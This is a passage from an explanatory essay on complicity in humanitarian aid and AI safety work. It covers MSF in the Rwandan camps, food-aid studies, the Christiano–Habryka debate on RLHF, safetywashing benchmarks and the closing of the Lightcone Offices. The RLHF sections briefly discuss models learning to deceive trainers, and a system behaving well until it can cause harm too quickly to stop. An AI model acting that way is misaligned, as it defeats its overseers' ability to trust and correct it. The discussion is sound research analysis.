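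*Condemned to repeat* (Terry, 2002) draws on the experience to make a wider criticism of aid, that humanitarian action meant to relieve suffering can prolong it by sustaining a conflict. Terry thinks agencies often treat the decision to help as if it needed no ethical discussion. Besides the Rwandan camps, she examines aid to Afghan, Central American and Cambodian refugees. To show how combatants manipulated relief, she also uses papers from the former Rwandan government and army, found in the camps after the camps were attacked and broken up in 1996.

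Joel Pauls Wohlgemut, a physician who reviewed the book, called her analysis of Rwanda remarkable but found the historical parallels forced. He was least persuaded that agencies could have avoided the disaster by learning from earlier camps. His criticism doesn't undermine most of her evidence about Rwanda, but it makes the book less useful for deciding when other agencies should withdraw.

### How complicity can come in degrees

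Bastos recalled Pécoul saying in Kigali that he looked in the mirror and saw "an accomplice to genocide". Bastos thought this was an exaggeration. Complicity means moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora, who has worked for MSF, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity has degrees and that a complicit act can sometimes be the right one on balance, although people often speak as though anyone who is complicit must stop.

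Their account uses four main factors:

- **Badness:** how serious the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** whether the helper acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to something wrong.
- **Contribution:** how much her act helped, including how central it was and how directly it led to the wrong.
- **Shared purpose:** how far she wanted what the wrongdoers wanted.

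They combine these factors roughly as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The result is provisional, because the good that an act does can still justify it. If a nurse could not have known that she was helping killers, her responsibility is zero, and because the factors are multiplied, so is her blame, however terrible their crimes. Shared purpose is added separately, so someone who supports a crime is still to blame when her help makes little difference.

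Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong has a badness of 10 and that an MSF doctor has a responsibility of 0.9. If her clinic's contribution is 0.02 and she doesn't share the leaders' aims, her score is 0.9 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.18. A manager who knowingly hands large stocks of food to the leaders might have a contribution of 0.2, giving a score of 1.8. A third worker does as little for the leaders as the doctor but supports their cause, with a shared purpose of 5, so his score is 0.18 + (0.9 × 5) = 4.68. In a similar case, a foreign logistician with MSF's Spanish section began attending meetings in the camp and repeating the leaders' claims that the genocide was historical revenge, and MSF sent him away.

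The scores can't show whether a clinic should close, because nobody has a common scale for blame and lives saved. But they help separate questions that the sections tended to treat as one. MSF did not contribute to the killings of April to July by treating refugees afterwards, but it could contribute to later wrongs, such as the leaders' violence in the camps and their plans for another war. Its responsibility for these grew with time. In May, De Torrenté shook hands with a mayor without knowing that he was a notorious killer, but by October every section knew who ran the camps.

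Staying during the cholera epidemic is easy to defend on this account. MSF may have added significantly to the leaders' power, but thousands of people needed treatment immediately. The case for staying weakened as the epidemic passed and other agencies became able to treat patients. A section that stayed could still contribute less to the leaders' power by checking its staff, refusing the leaders' lists and working with the people least able to get help elsewhere. The Belgian section's plans to treat children and reduce wages make sense for this reason.

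By leaving, the French section could end its contribution and deny the leaders the use of its name, but it would also stop treating people who had done nothing wrong. On Lepora and Goodin's account, calling the section an accomplice does not settle whether it should have left. Whether another agency would replace it doesn't settle this either. An agency that another would replace may add little to the leaders' power, but its patients also lose little when it goes. Leaving was therefore probably easier to justify in Lumasi, the Tanzanian camp where other sections were ready to take over, than in Bukavu, where the French section had trouble finding competent replacements.

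### What the withdrawal changed

The French section left Zaire in November 1994 and Tanzania in December. Some of this withdrawal would have happened anyway. In September the section had planned to close its Goma mission by the end of October, and its contract in Bukavu ran until the end of November, with a possible extension. The decision changed more in Tanzania, where the 1995 budget was awaiting Terry's signature when the fax arrived.

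Other agencies reduced the practical effect of the French section's withdrawal. About 80 organisations were working in Goma by late September, and Terry reported that the Dutch and Spanish sections in Tanzania wanted to move into the French clinics at once, partly to weaken the impact of the withdrawal, which they were ashamed of. This was good for the patients, but it also meant that the leaders were unlikely to lose much aid. In Bukavu, by contrast, the French had already handed over programmes but had to take them back because the new agencies ran them badly.

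The publicity is harder to judge because the withdrawal coincided with a joint campaign. On 2 November, MSF and other agencies in Goma declared that they might leave unless somebody separated the former army and political leaders from the refugees. Parisel remembered three days of constant coverage in the English-language media, and thought the joint statement had a greater effect than the French decision. He doubted that all the agencies would have carried out their threat. Five days after the statement, the French section's president told a newspaper that the section had already decided to leave. This angered the other sections because it broke their agreement to wait.

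Samantha Bolton, MSF's press officer for the region, recalled that the militias responded to the agencies' statement by setting up civilian groups to deal with the agencies and moving some of their bases just outside the camps, while keeping control. The UN Security Council did not send the police force the agencies had asked for. In 1995 UNHCR paid Zairean soldiers to provide security instead, which restored some order but did not remove the leaders.

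The Belgian and Dutch sections eventually reached a similar conclusion to the French. In July 1995, with no real improvement, they decided to end their programmes in the camps, which they did at the end of the year. The extra year gave their strategy of pressing for change more time, but it didn't break the leaders' power. This doesn't show that the French were right to leave in 1994, since their departure didn't break it either, and the sections that stayed were able to keep treating patients.

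In 1996 armed groups based in the camps were attacking Zairean civilians and still held many refugees hostage. That autumn, the new Rwandan government and its allies in Zaire attacked the camps and emptied them. Hundreds of thousands of refugees returned to Rwanda, but many others fled deeper into Zaire, where soldiers hunted and killed large numbers of them. *Speaking Out* (2022), an MSF podcast page, describes MSF teams' attempts to help the survivors. If all of MSF had left in 1994, the war might still have followed, because governments and other organisations provided most of the aid. A withdrawal by every agency might have broken the leaders' hold on the camps, but the refugees might have starved first.

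### Food aid and civil war

The camps show that armed groups can live off aid, but not how often aid makes wars worse. Comparing countries that receive a lot of food aid with those that receive little can't answer the question, because donors send food to places already at war. So in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, the economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian (2014) looked for changes in aid that were unrelated to a recipient's needs.

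Nunn and Qian used American wheat harvests to study whether food aid increases civil conflict. Under its farm policy, the United States government bought surplus wheat, so after a good harvest it had more to ship abroad as aid the next year. Their study covered 125 countries outside the group of rich industrial nations from 1971 to 2006, and compared those that regularly received American food with those that rarely did, in years after large and small harvests. If conflict rose more among the regular recipients after large harvests, they attributed the difference to the additional food.

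They estimated that giving 10% more food aid to a country receiving the average amount raised the probability of civil conflict in a given year by about 0.7 percentage points. The aid seemed to prolong existing conflicts, but they found no robust effect on whether new civil wars began. This fits what Terry saw in the camps, where aid supported fighters who were already organised.

Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett challenged Nunn and Qian's method in *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict* (2017), and later published a version of their argument in *The Economic Journal*. They pointed out that American wheat production and civil conflict had both risen for part of the period and then fallen. Conflict followed this pattern more strongly in the countries that regularly received food aid, so the method could attribute the rise and fall in conflict to wheat even if the two were unrelated.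 Nunn and Qian had allowed for trends shared by all countries in a region, but this could not remove a trend that was stronger among regular recipients.

To test for the problem, Christian and Barrett shuffled the aid shipments among recipient countries. A country's recorded aid then no longer matched what it had received, so a sound method should have shown no effect. The method they were testing still tended to indicate that aid increased conflict. In simulations, it could give this result even when they had made food aid reduce conflict.

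Their criticism is strong enough that the 0.7 percentage point figure shouldn't guide a decision about aid. But it doesn't show that food aid is harmless, because a method that can find harm where there is none can't rule harm out. *The Robust Relationship between US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Chu, Henderson and Wang, 2017) had reproduced Nunn and Qian's result with a more flexible statistical model, but that model also relied on the wheat harvests, so the main objection still applies.

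Studies that compare areas within a country avoid some of these difficulties. In *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (2017), Christoph Zürcher reviewed 19 studies of aid during civil wars and concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it. The risk was greatest where armed groups could steal the aid or had reason to sabotage it, and aid reduced violence only in places that were already fairly secure. Most of this research concerns development projects, so it can't show how many lives an emergency clinic saves or how many deaths it causes. But it supports the attention that all the MSF sections gave to who controlled the camps, since they couldn't have judged whether the aid was contributing to a war from its amount or from the good intentions of the people delivering it.

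## Safety research that may have sped up AI development

MSF's doctors could see who was misusing their aid, but any harm that AI safety researchers do is harder to see. A method that makes an AI system behave better may also make it easier to sell. That would give investors more reason to fund the stronger systems that many of these researchers fear. In early 2023, the safety researcher Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka publicly debated whether this had already happened.

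They disagreed about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training the language models behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text. People then rank several of its answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict these rankings, so it can score answers nobody has read. Finally, the developers train the first model to give answers that score well.

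Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came out of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it from 2017 to 2020 at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people rate a system's actions and train it to choose the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop. But the more ambitious methods he had in mind also relied on expensive human judgements, and most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on these was impractical. He wanted to show that it could be done so that people would start on the harder problems.

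OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. Eight weeks later, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Habryka replied in the comments that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck, drawn billions of dollars into AI and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. In messages collected in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he gave this as one of his reasons for closing a shared office for safety researchers.

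### When others would have found the method

Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF. He thought it made little difference to companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, but that more people would have had a reason to work on it as it became more valuable. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and had turned to language models after OpenAI's GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano expected that Schulman would have come up with RLHF or something equally good.

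Habryka was unimpressed by this example, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted to see similar teams at organisations with no links to Christiano, but the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also complained that people who worked on RLHF had earlier told him that the work probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano answered that he had never thought this, and had only claimed that doing the work early was valuable.

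Replaceability reduces the credit for work as well as the blame. One commenter concluded that RLHF research must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't. Christiano rejected both conclusions, saying that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that any harm still has to be compared with the benefits. George's weapons laboratory would have filled his post at once, but for RLHF the answer depends mostly on how much later others would have done the work.

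Christiano's claim about imitation was easier to check, because OpenAI had released one model trained by imitating highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. He had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Users in the discussion disagreed about its size, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

Then Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for aggressive replies. Habryka accepted an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next best method didn't yield a product anyone could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Neither had inside knowledge. But Habryka had a reasonable point that a modest improvement in the average answer can be worth a great deal to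 a company if it comes with far fewer appalling ones.

### How much investment it caused

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano called the estimate unreasonable. He listed other causes of investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it and Google's decisions about its own models. He suspected that if Habryka's method were applied to every cause, the effects would add up to far more than the total.

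The two men had different totals in mind. Habryka counted everything that companies and governments might spend on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he would probably accept that figure. A third participant thought the total was far too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined. If so, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending, and either Habryka's estimate was too high or the effect was much larger than Christiano had accepted.

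Another comment corrected the objection about adding up, pointing out that many events can each have a large effect without exceeding the total variation. If AI investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, and 100 independent causes contribute equally to the variation, each can still typically move investment by $10 billion. This is because the squares of the effects add up, and 100 × 10² equals 100².

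In February, Reuters reported an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Habryka then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, as he wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so by his account much of the $10 billion was investment that came a little early.

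### What the lost time was worth

Both men eventually measured the harm by how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Christiano guessed that OpenAI could have delayed it by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks. He guessed that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI spending, because a good part of it would go more directly towards building AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

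Christiano later added a footnote to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* about his own work. His wild guess was that his four years on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, but not in the top ten.

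They also disagreed about how much a lost week matters. Christiano thought that most useful safety research would happen when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so a week lost in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk, mattered much less than a week lost near the end. He also argued that holding progress back early leads to faster progress later, when companies discover what they have been missing and raise their spending from a lower level. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of delay. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxation.

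Habryka thought that more time improves humanity's chances of survival, and that the number of companies in the race may matter more than weeks of extra time. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and feared that governments would find it much harder to regulate AI once both companies were committed to it. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

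*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a further reason to value slower progress. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. This supports Habryka if the acceleration lasts, but it is a weaker answer to Christiano, who expected early acceleration to leave less room for a sudden rush later, when time is more valuable.

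### What safety gained

Christiano argued that RLHF helped safety research partly because it is hard to persuade anyone to work on the subtle failures of a method that nobody has built, especially while models still fail in more ordinary ways. RLHF gave researchers a method to test and components they could use in later proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge. He thought they also gained practical experience that would be useful even if a future solution looked quite different.

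But he conceded that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and only began to work on later models. He had expected some of them to give interesting results on models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on approaches that suited small models in the meantime. He called this the most convincing argument against the work's impact.

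Habryka believed that RLHF had harmed safety in some ways. In October 2022 he had written that it makes a badly aligned system look well behaved, so people take the danger less seriously, and that it rewards more capable systems for deceiving their trainers. Christiano agreed that models trained this way might learn to please their judges by harmful means, but he thought researchers would understand that danger sooner by producing small examples of it than by hoping nobody would ever use RLHF. He also doubted that companies would have looked for deeper solutions if the obvious faults had remained, since they could have patched most of them in cruder ways.

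### How the months can reverse the answer

The following example uses invented values. Suppose RLHF research did 10 units of good for safety and each month of lost time does 10 units of harm. If m is the number of months by which RLHF brought AGI forward, the total effect is:

10 - 10m

The middle of Christiano's range for ChatGPT's effect is about 0.6 months, and the middle of Habryka's is about 2.8. If half of the effect came from RLHF, which was Habryka's minimum, m is 0.3 using Christiano's figure and 1.4 using Habryka's. With everything else unchanged, the research comes out at +7 in the first case and -4 in the second, and the sign changes when m is one month.

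People who agreed on how many months were lost could still disagree about whether the research did more harm than good. If later events cancel four fifths of the harm, as Christiano's argument about delay might suggest, each lost month does 2 units of harm instead of 10. With Habryka's 1.4 months, the total is then 10 - 2.8 = +7.2, and the research would have to speed up AI development by more than five months for the total to be negative. If the safety gain was 2 units instead of 10, because the work came too early to be very useful, the total would be -1 even with Christiano's 0.3 months and the full 10 units of harm per month.

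### Whether useless work is the larger worry

Christiano also says that for people who seriously try to do good, the possibility that their "work doesn't matter" is usually a bigger concern than the possibility that it "was net bad". Suppose a project has a 30% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 60% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of doing 5 units of harm. Its expected value is 3 - 0.5 = 2.5. Removing the risk of harm would add 0.5, while turning half of the useless outcomes into good ones would add 3. A researcher with these prospects should spend most of her effort on making the work useful.

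The claim depends on harms being about as small as benefits. If the possible harm were 50 units, the project would have an expected value of -2, and preventing the harm would come first. Christiano allows for exceptions, such as attempts to gain power or undermine other people's plans, and he is sympathetic to much greater caution in biosecurity. His argument for AI is that even if he tried full time to speed it up, his share of that huge effort would be much smaller than his share of the small effort to make AI safe. One reply was that people who are right about the dangers of AI may also foresee its development better than others, in which case each of them could speed it up by far more than their share of the workforce.

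RLHF is a difficult case for the claim because both worries apply to it. Its benefits to safety came later than Christiano had hoped and may have been small for several years, while companies found a use for it almost at once. A method that works may matter a great deal to companies and very little to safety. Christiano's own list of ways his work could turn out badly included the possibility that alignment research would hasten dangerous AI.

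If his own estimate of one to four weeks is right, the harm was small and the general claim holds. If Habryka's is right, a single line of safety research may have done more harm than the waste from many useless projects. The case can't serve as an independent test of the claim, because the two disagree about how large the harm was. It is still a reason to ask, before starting a safety project, who would pay for the result if it worked.

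### Measuring whether safety is separate from capability

Some researchers have tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always means safer behaviour. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and -100% means one is the reverse of the other.

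| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to extract harmful answers | -31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | -66.8% |
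| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -87.5% |

Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the first three safety tests in the table correlated with capability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety tests have this problem. A company can raise its score on such a test by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. They also found that people could not reliably predict from verbal arguments which tests would be separate from capability.

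MT-Bench is the most relevant of these to RLHF, which trains models to give answers people prefer. But its correlation with capability shows only that more capable models do better on the test. It doesn't show that work on preferences makes models more capable or attracts investment. Research can also speed up the industry when the property it improves doesn't correlate with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, so by this measure it is a distinct safety property, yet Habryka thought that stopping chatbots from saying unacceptable things was what had allowed companies to sell them.

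Later studies show that the answer also varies with what researchers measure. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between safety and a popular measure of general ability. This is one of the more encouraging results for people who want to work on safety alone. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 tests and found a more mixed pattern. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more strongly related to capability than to other tests of the same property, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was negative. Refusing harmful requests was more distinct, but models that did it well also tended to refuse harmless requests.

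Desai and colleagues also found that results often matched more closely between tests with the same scoring method than between tests meant to measure the same property. Some of the apparent overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers write and score the questions.

Small samples can also mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. One of their measures was how often a model correctly recognised harmless behaviour as harmless. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 across 20. When they gave equal weight to recognising harmful and harmless behaviour, the correlation across the same 20 models was 0.71. Depending on the measure, someone could use the same models to argue that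 safety follows capability or that it barely does.

Comparing models from the same company avoids some differences in training. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to everyday situations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general improvements would predict. Safety work can evidently achieve things that greater capability alone does not, which weakens the idea that safety research is only capability research under another name.

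*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes a speculative proposal for a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a set limit. This would exclude some capability research relabelled as safety work, but not a project that leaves a model's abilities unchanged while making the model much easier to sell, which was Habryka's complaint about RLHF.

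### Reinforcement learning in later models

Developers of the most advanced models now use reinforcement learning far more widely than they did in 2023. Besides rewarding answers that people like, they train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the result. This doesn't prove that Habryka was right about RLHF, because training a model to solve equations doesn't require human rankings, and reinforcement learning is decades older than Christiano's work at OpenAI. Tools and experience from RLHF may have helped the teams that built the newer systems, though it is hard to tell how much time this saved them.

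The spread of RLHF fits both Christiano's and Habryka's accounts. Christiano had said that RLHF would become more important and that more people would have a reason to develop it, and Habryka had said that companies needed it. Habryka's request for independent teams is also harder to satisfy now, because companies that adopted RLHF after ChatGPT had already seen it succeed. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of when they would have developed it on their own.

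## Closing the Lightcone Offices in 2023

Habryka's worry about RLHF was one of several that led him to close an office where other people did safety research. The effect of an office is harder to trace than that of a training method. Someone who helps invent a method can at least find out who uses it, but an office's effect depends on everything its users go on to do.

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, California, in August 2021. It offered free desks and meals to people working on existential risks, which are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. It also welcomed effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and rationalists, who try to think more clearly. The two movements overlap, and many rationalists met through LessWrong. Three small organisations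 had their main offices there.

According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, an estimated 500 to 600 people used the space, including guests and people who came only for parties. Lightcone spent about $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, and its core staff put in time worth about $75,000 a year. That comes to nearly $1.4 million a year, or about $1,160 a month for each of 100 regular users. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a WeWork, a commercial shared office, to test demand quickly. It then kept a flexible arrangement for about a year while it looked for somewhere permanent.

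Some users thought the office was extremely valuable. One had spent a summer there with MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and commented on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that being around other researchers had helped them learn more than three times as fast. That is a personal impression, but it is the kind of benefit Lightcone had hoped for. Still, in January 2023 Ben Pace, who ran the office with Habryka, announced that it would close on 24 March.

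### Why a useful office might do harm

Habryka had always believed that the office's value depended heavily on whether the field around it was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. Helping everybody in the field work faster was an excellent use of money if the field was on track, but would make things worse otherwise. In the earlier model's terms, he was worried about the office's size effect.

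Habryka had doubted the field for some time before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its customers lost access to billions of dollars. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors. FTX money had paid for some of Lightcone's work. Habryka thought the fraud was unusual mainly in its scale. He saw the same loose attitude to honesty elsewhere in the field, along with a readiness to justify aggressive plans by the good they were supposed to do.

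The field's links to AI companies also troubled Habryka. He believed that its people and ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI had made more people want to build it. When a commenter asked how much sooner AGI would come because of the field, he put the chance of a difference of more than ten years at about 3%, because he thought hardware would have become cheap enough within a decade for somebody else to try the same methods. A much smaller effect would still worry him, because he places a high value on extra time before AGI. He also said that a large part of what the office did was lead people to jobs at these companies, so he saw some of the harm as ongoing.

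Pace was troubled by who benefited from the offices. Lightcone invited people whose work it respected, but also people in good standing with the wider movement, such as those with major funding or widely read research. By Pace's account, this second group had dominated his choices for a year, and it increasingly included people he didn't believe were there for ethical reasons. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about research or working out how to get rewarded. Pace feared that people with other aims would take over resources meant for reducing risk.

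Lightcone turned some people away, and Habryka wrote that he had sometimes given in to social pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward. He thought this was probably a terrible mistake. He also worried that the office had created a social hierarchy based on things he didn't care about.

He acknowledged another possible motive. His social world had become more professional and lost much of what he liked about it, and he knew that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the past. This doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to check it with people who hadn't experienced the same loss.

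Habryka thought harm was likely enough that he could no longer justify the effort and money while he reconsidered, though he never claimed to know that the field was harmful. He expected that in many possible futures, perhaps most, he would return to building it with new conviction. Closing the office was consistent with that expectation, just as enlarging a field with a 60% chance of being good could be a bad bet in the earlier model.

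### Reasons that did not depend on harm

Some of Pace's reasons for closing the offices would have applied even if he had fully trusted the field. Lightcone was renovating the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, and he thought he needed to spend between a fifth and a half of his week at the office to understand how it was working. Offices are also hard to experiment with, because once people have desks, they mostly want the host to keep the place running and leave them alone.

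He was disappointed by how little people did for each other. There were exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks, but he saw few new projects between people who hadn't known each other for a long time. MATS participants stayed for two and a half months. He would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then invest more in the best of them.

The bills were large, but money mattered less than one might expect. Pace believed that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, would have kept paying. He later explained that he had thought the office worth supporting even in its last six months, and wanted to move on mainly because Lightcone could do something better. Habryka, by contrast, wanted to step back from the whole field and ask whether Lightcone was improving the world at all.

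These two reasons call for different behaviour towards the people who lose their desks. An organisation with better things to do should be glad if somebody else takes over the office, but one that thinks the office does harm should hope that nobody does. Pace gave the users about eight weeks' notice and offered to put anyone who wanted to stay in touch with the landlord, which fits the first reason better than the second.

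A commenter understood that the organisations in the building had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders who supported Lightcone. If so, the closure removed little from the field and mainly freed Lightcone's staff for other work. Lightcone's decision to act on its own judgement was also less risky for everyone else, because they could reverse most of the consequences by renting another building.

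Before the announcement, Pace spoke for about 45 minutes each with the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users. He heard about good effects he hadn't known of and came away more hopeful about building something similar in future. The conversations didn't change the decision, but they may help explain why Lightcone's next project was another building.

### What the critics said

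One commenter thought Habryka was judging the office by the whole field. The commenter argued that even if the field did more harm than good, it was very unlikely that every project supporting it was harmful too. The office helped some parts of the field much more than others, and people there seemed to agree that speeding up AI was bad. The commenter couldn't see how giving them office space would produce another FTX or another AI company.

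Pace answered with a story about how it might. A clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics gains a good reputation in the movement and is invited to the office. There he recruits talented people who expect to do good, then uses them for something corrupt. Pace thought Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried work there five years earlier if he had asked. The story is plausible, but it describes a failure to choose the right people, and another commenter asked why Lightcone couldn't have chosen better.

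Pace replied that he had been trying to be a good custodian of the community, and that Lightcone had no right to decide alone who belonged to it. He had deliberately welcomed people from poorly connected countries and organisations, even when their work didn't excite him. He compared the office to a department of a large company. The department's staff may do their jobs well and make sensible choices, but they are still contributing to what the company does if another department cheats customers or the chief executive steals.

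The comparison works best for a department that can't choose what it supports, such as a company's recruiters, who don't decide which products the new staff will make. But Lightcone could have limited its help to people whose work it trusted, and Pace's description of himself as a custodian explains why it hadn't. His reply is therefore a good argument against giving general support to a field that may be doing harm, but a weaker one against running any office at all.

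Another critic objected that the harsh verdict assumed alignment was very hard. The critic had cut their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and now expected researchers to solve most problems by testing and improving real systems. The office had helped train such researchers, so the critic thought its effect had been massively positive. Someone else replied that alignment being easy wouldn't by itself prove that Lightcone had helped.

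A third commenter offered a way to connect the two views. If alignment is fairly easy, the safety work an office supports may outweigh the harm from any progress it adds to AI capabilities, but if alignment is very hard, the safety work achieves little and the added capabilities still do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the added capabilities do 4 units of harm either way, while the safety work does 10 units of good if alignment is easy and 1 if it is hard. The office's net effect is then +6 in the first case and -3 in the second. Its expected effect is positive only if the chance that alignment is easy is above one in three, the point at which the expected gain (6 × 1/3) equals the expected loss (3 × 2/3).

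The critic who thought alignment was easy still supported the closure, which suggests that Pace's more ordinary reasons could provide much of the justification for it.

Someone else asked what OpenAI's founding more than seven years earlier had to do with an office in 2023. Closing the office couldn't undo what the field had done in 2015, so that harm mattered only as evidence about what the field would do next. Habryka replied that FTX had collapsed in the last six months and that the race between OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing. He thought people in the field cared whether they caused harm but had predictable biases that kept them from noticing it or stopping. He answered the point about timing, but it's still unclear how much later harm anyone could prevent by removing desks that other funders were willing to replace.

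People also disagreed about who counts as part of the field. Habryka had written that a substantial share of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the subject look respectable. One commenter guessed that the share was only 10% to 20%. A DeepMind researcher agreed that some of his own work had this purpose, and defended it, but rejected Habryka's suggestion that nearly all of DeepMind's safety work did. Another reader suspected that Habryka and the first commenter were counting different people, since Habryka seemed to include many AI company staff and grant recipients whom the commenter left out. Whether the field seems good or bad on average can also depend on who is counted, even when the facts are the same.

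Another objection was about cost. One reader put it at $185,000 a month by mistakenly treating the yearly figure for staff time as a monthly one. Another reader used this total to argue that the same money could pay for 50 new researchers in Europe. By that reader's estimate, the office made 30 full-time workers a third more productive, which was like adding ten. At the correct cost of about $116,000 a month, the money would pay for about 31 researchers in Europe, so that option still looks about three times as good.

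Pace doubted that the 50 would do useful work. In his experience, people who are given free money usually produce very little, or existing incentives lead them to do something else. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams and good incentives already existed, because the host could then help people without selecting them very carefully. But this defence of the old office fails if the field's incentives are bad, as he and Habryka had come to suspect.

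### Lighthaven

Lightcone had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn. Instead it turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings for conferences, courses and retreats. In its announcement, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone quoted a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects it considered good for the world.

In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone had regretted the old office and then put so much effort into Lighthaven, which looked like a more expensive version of it. Habryka answered that Lighthaven charges for most things and mainly hosts programmes. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, work there permanently, whereas more than 100 had regular access to the old office. He felt good about supporting this smaller group, but said giving the same services to everyone from the old office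 would probably do more harm than good. Pace pointed out that in 2023 he had already said he wanted something like a continuing festival, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

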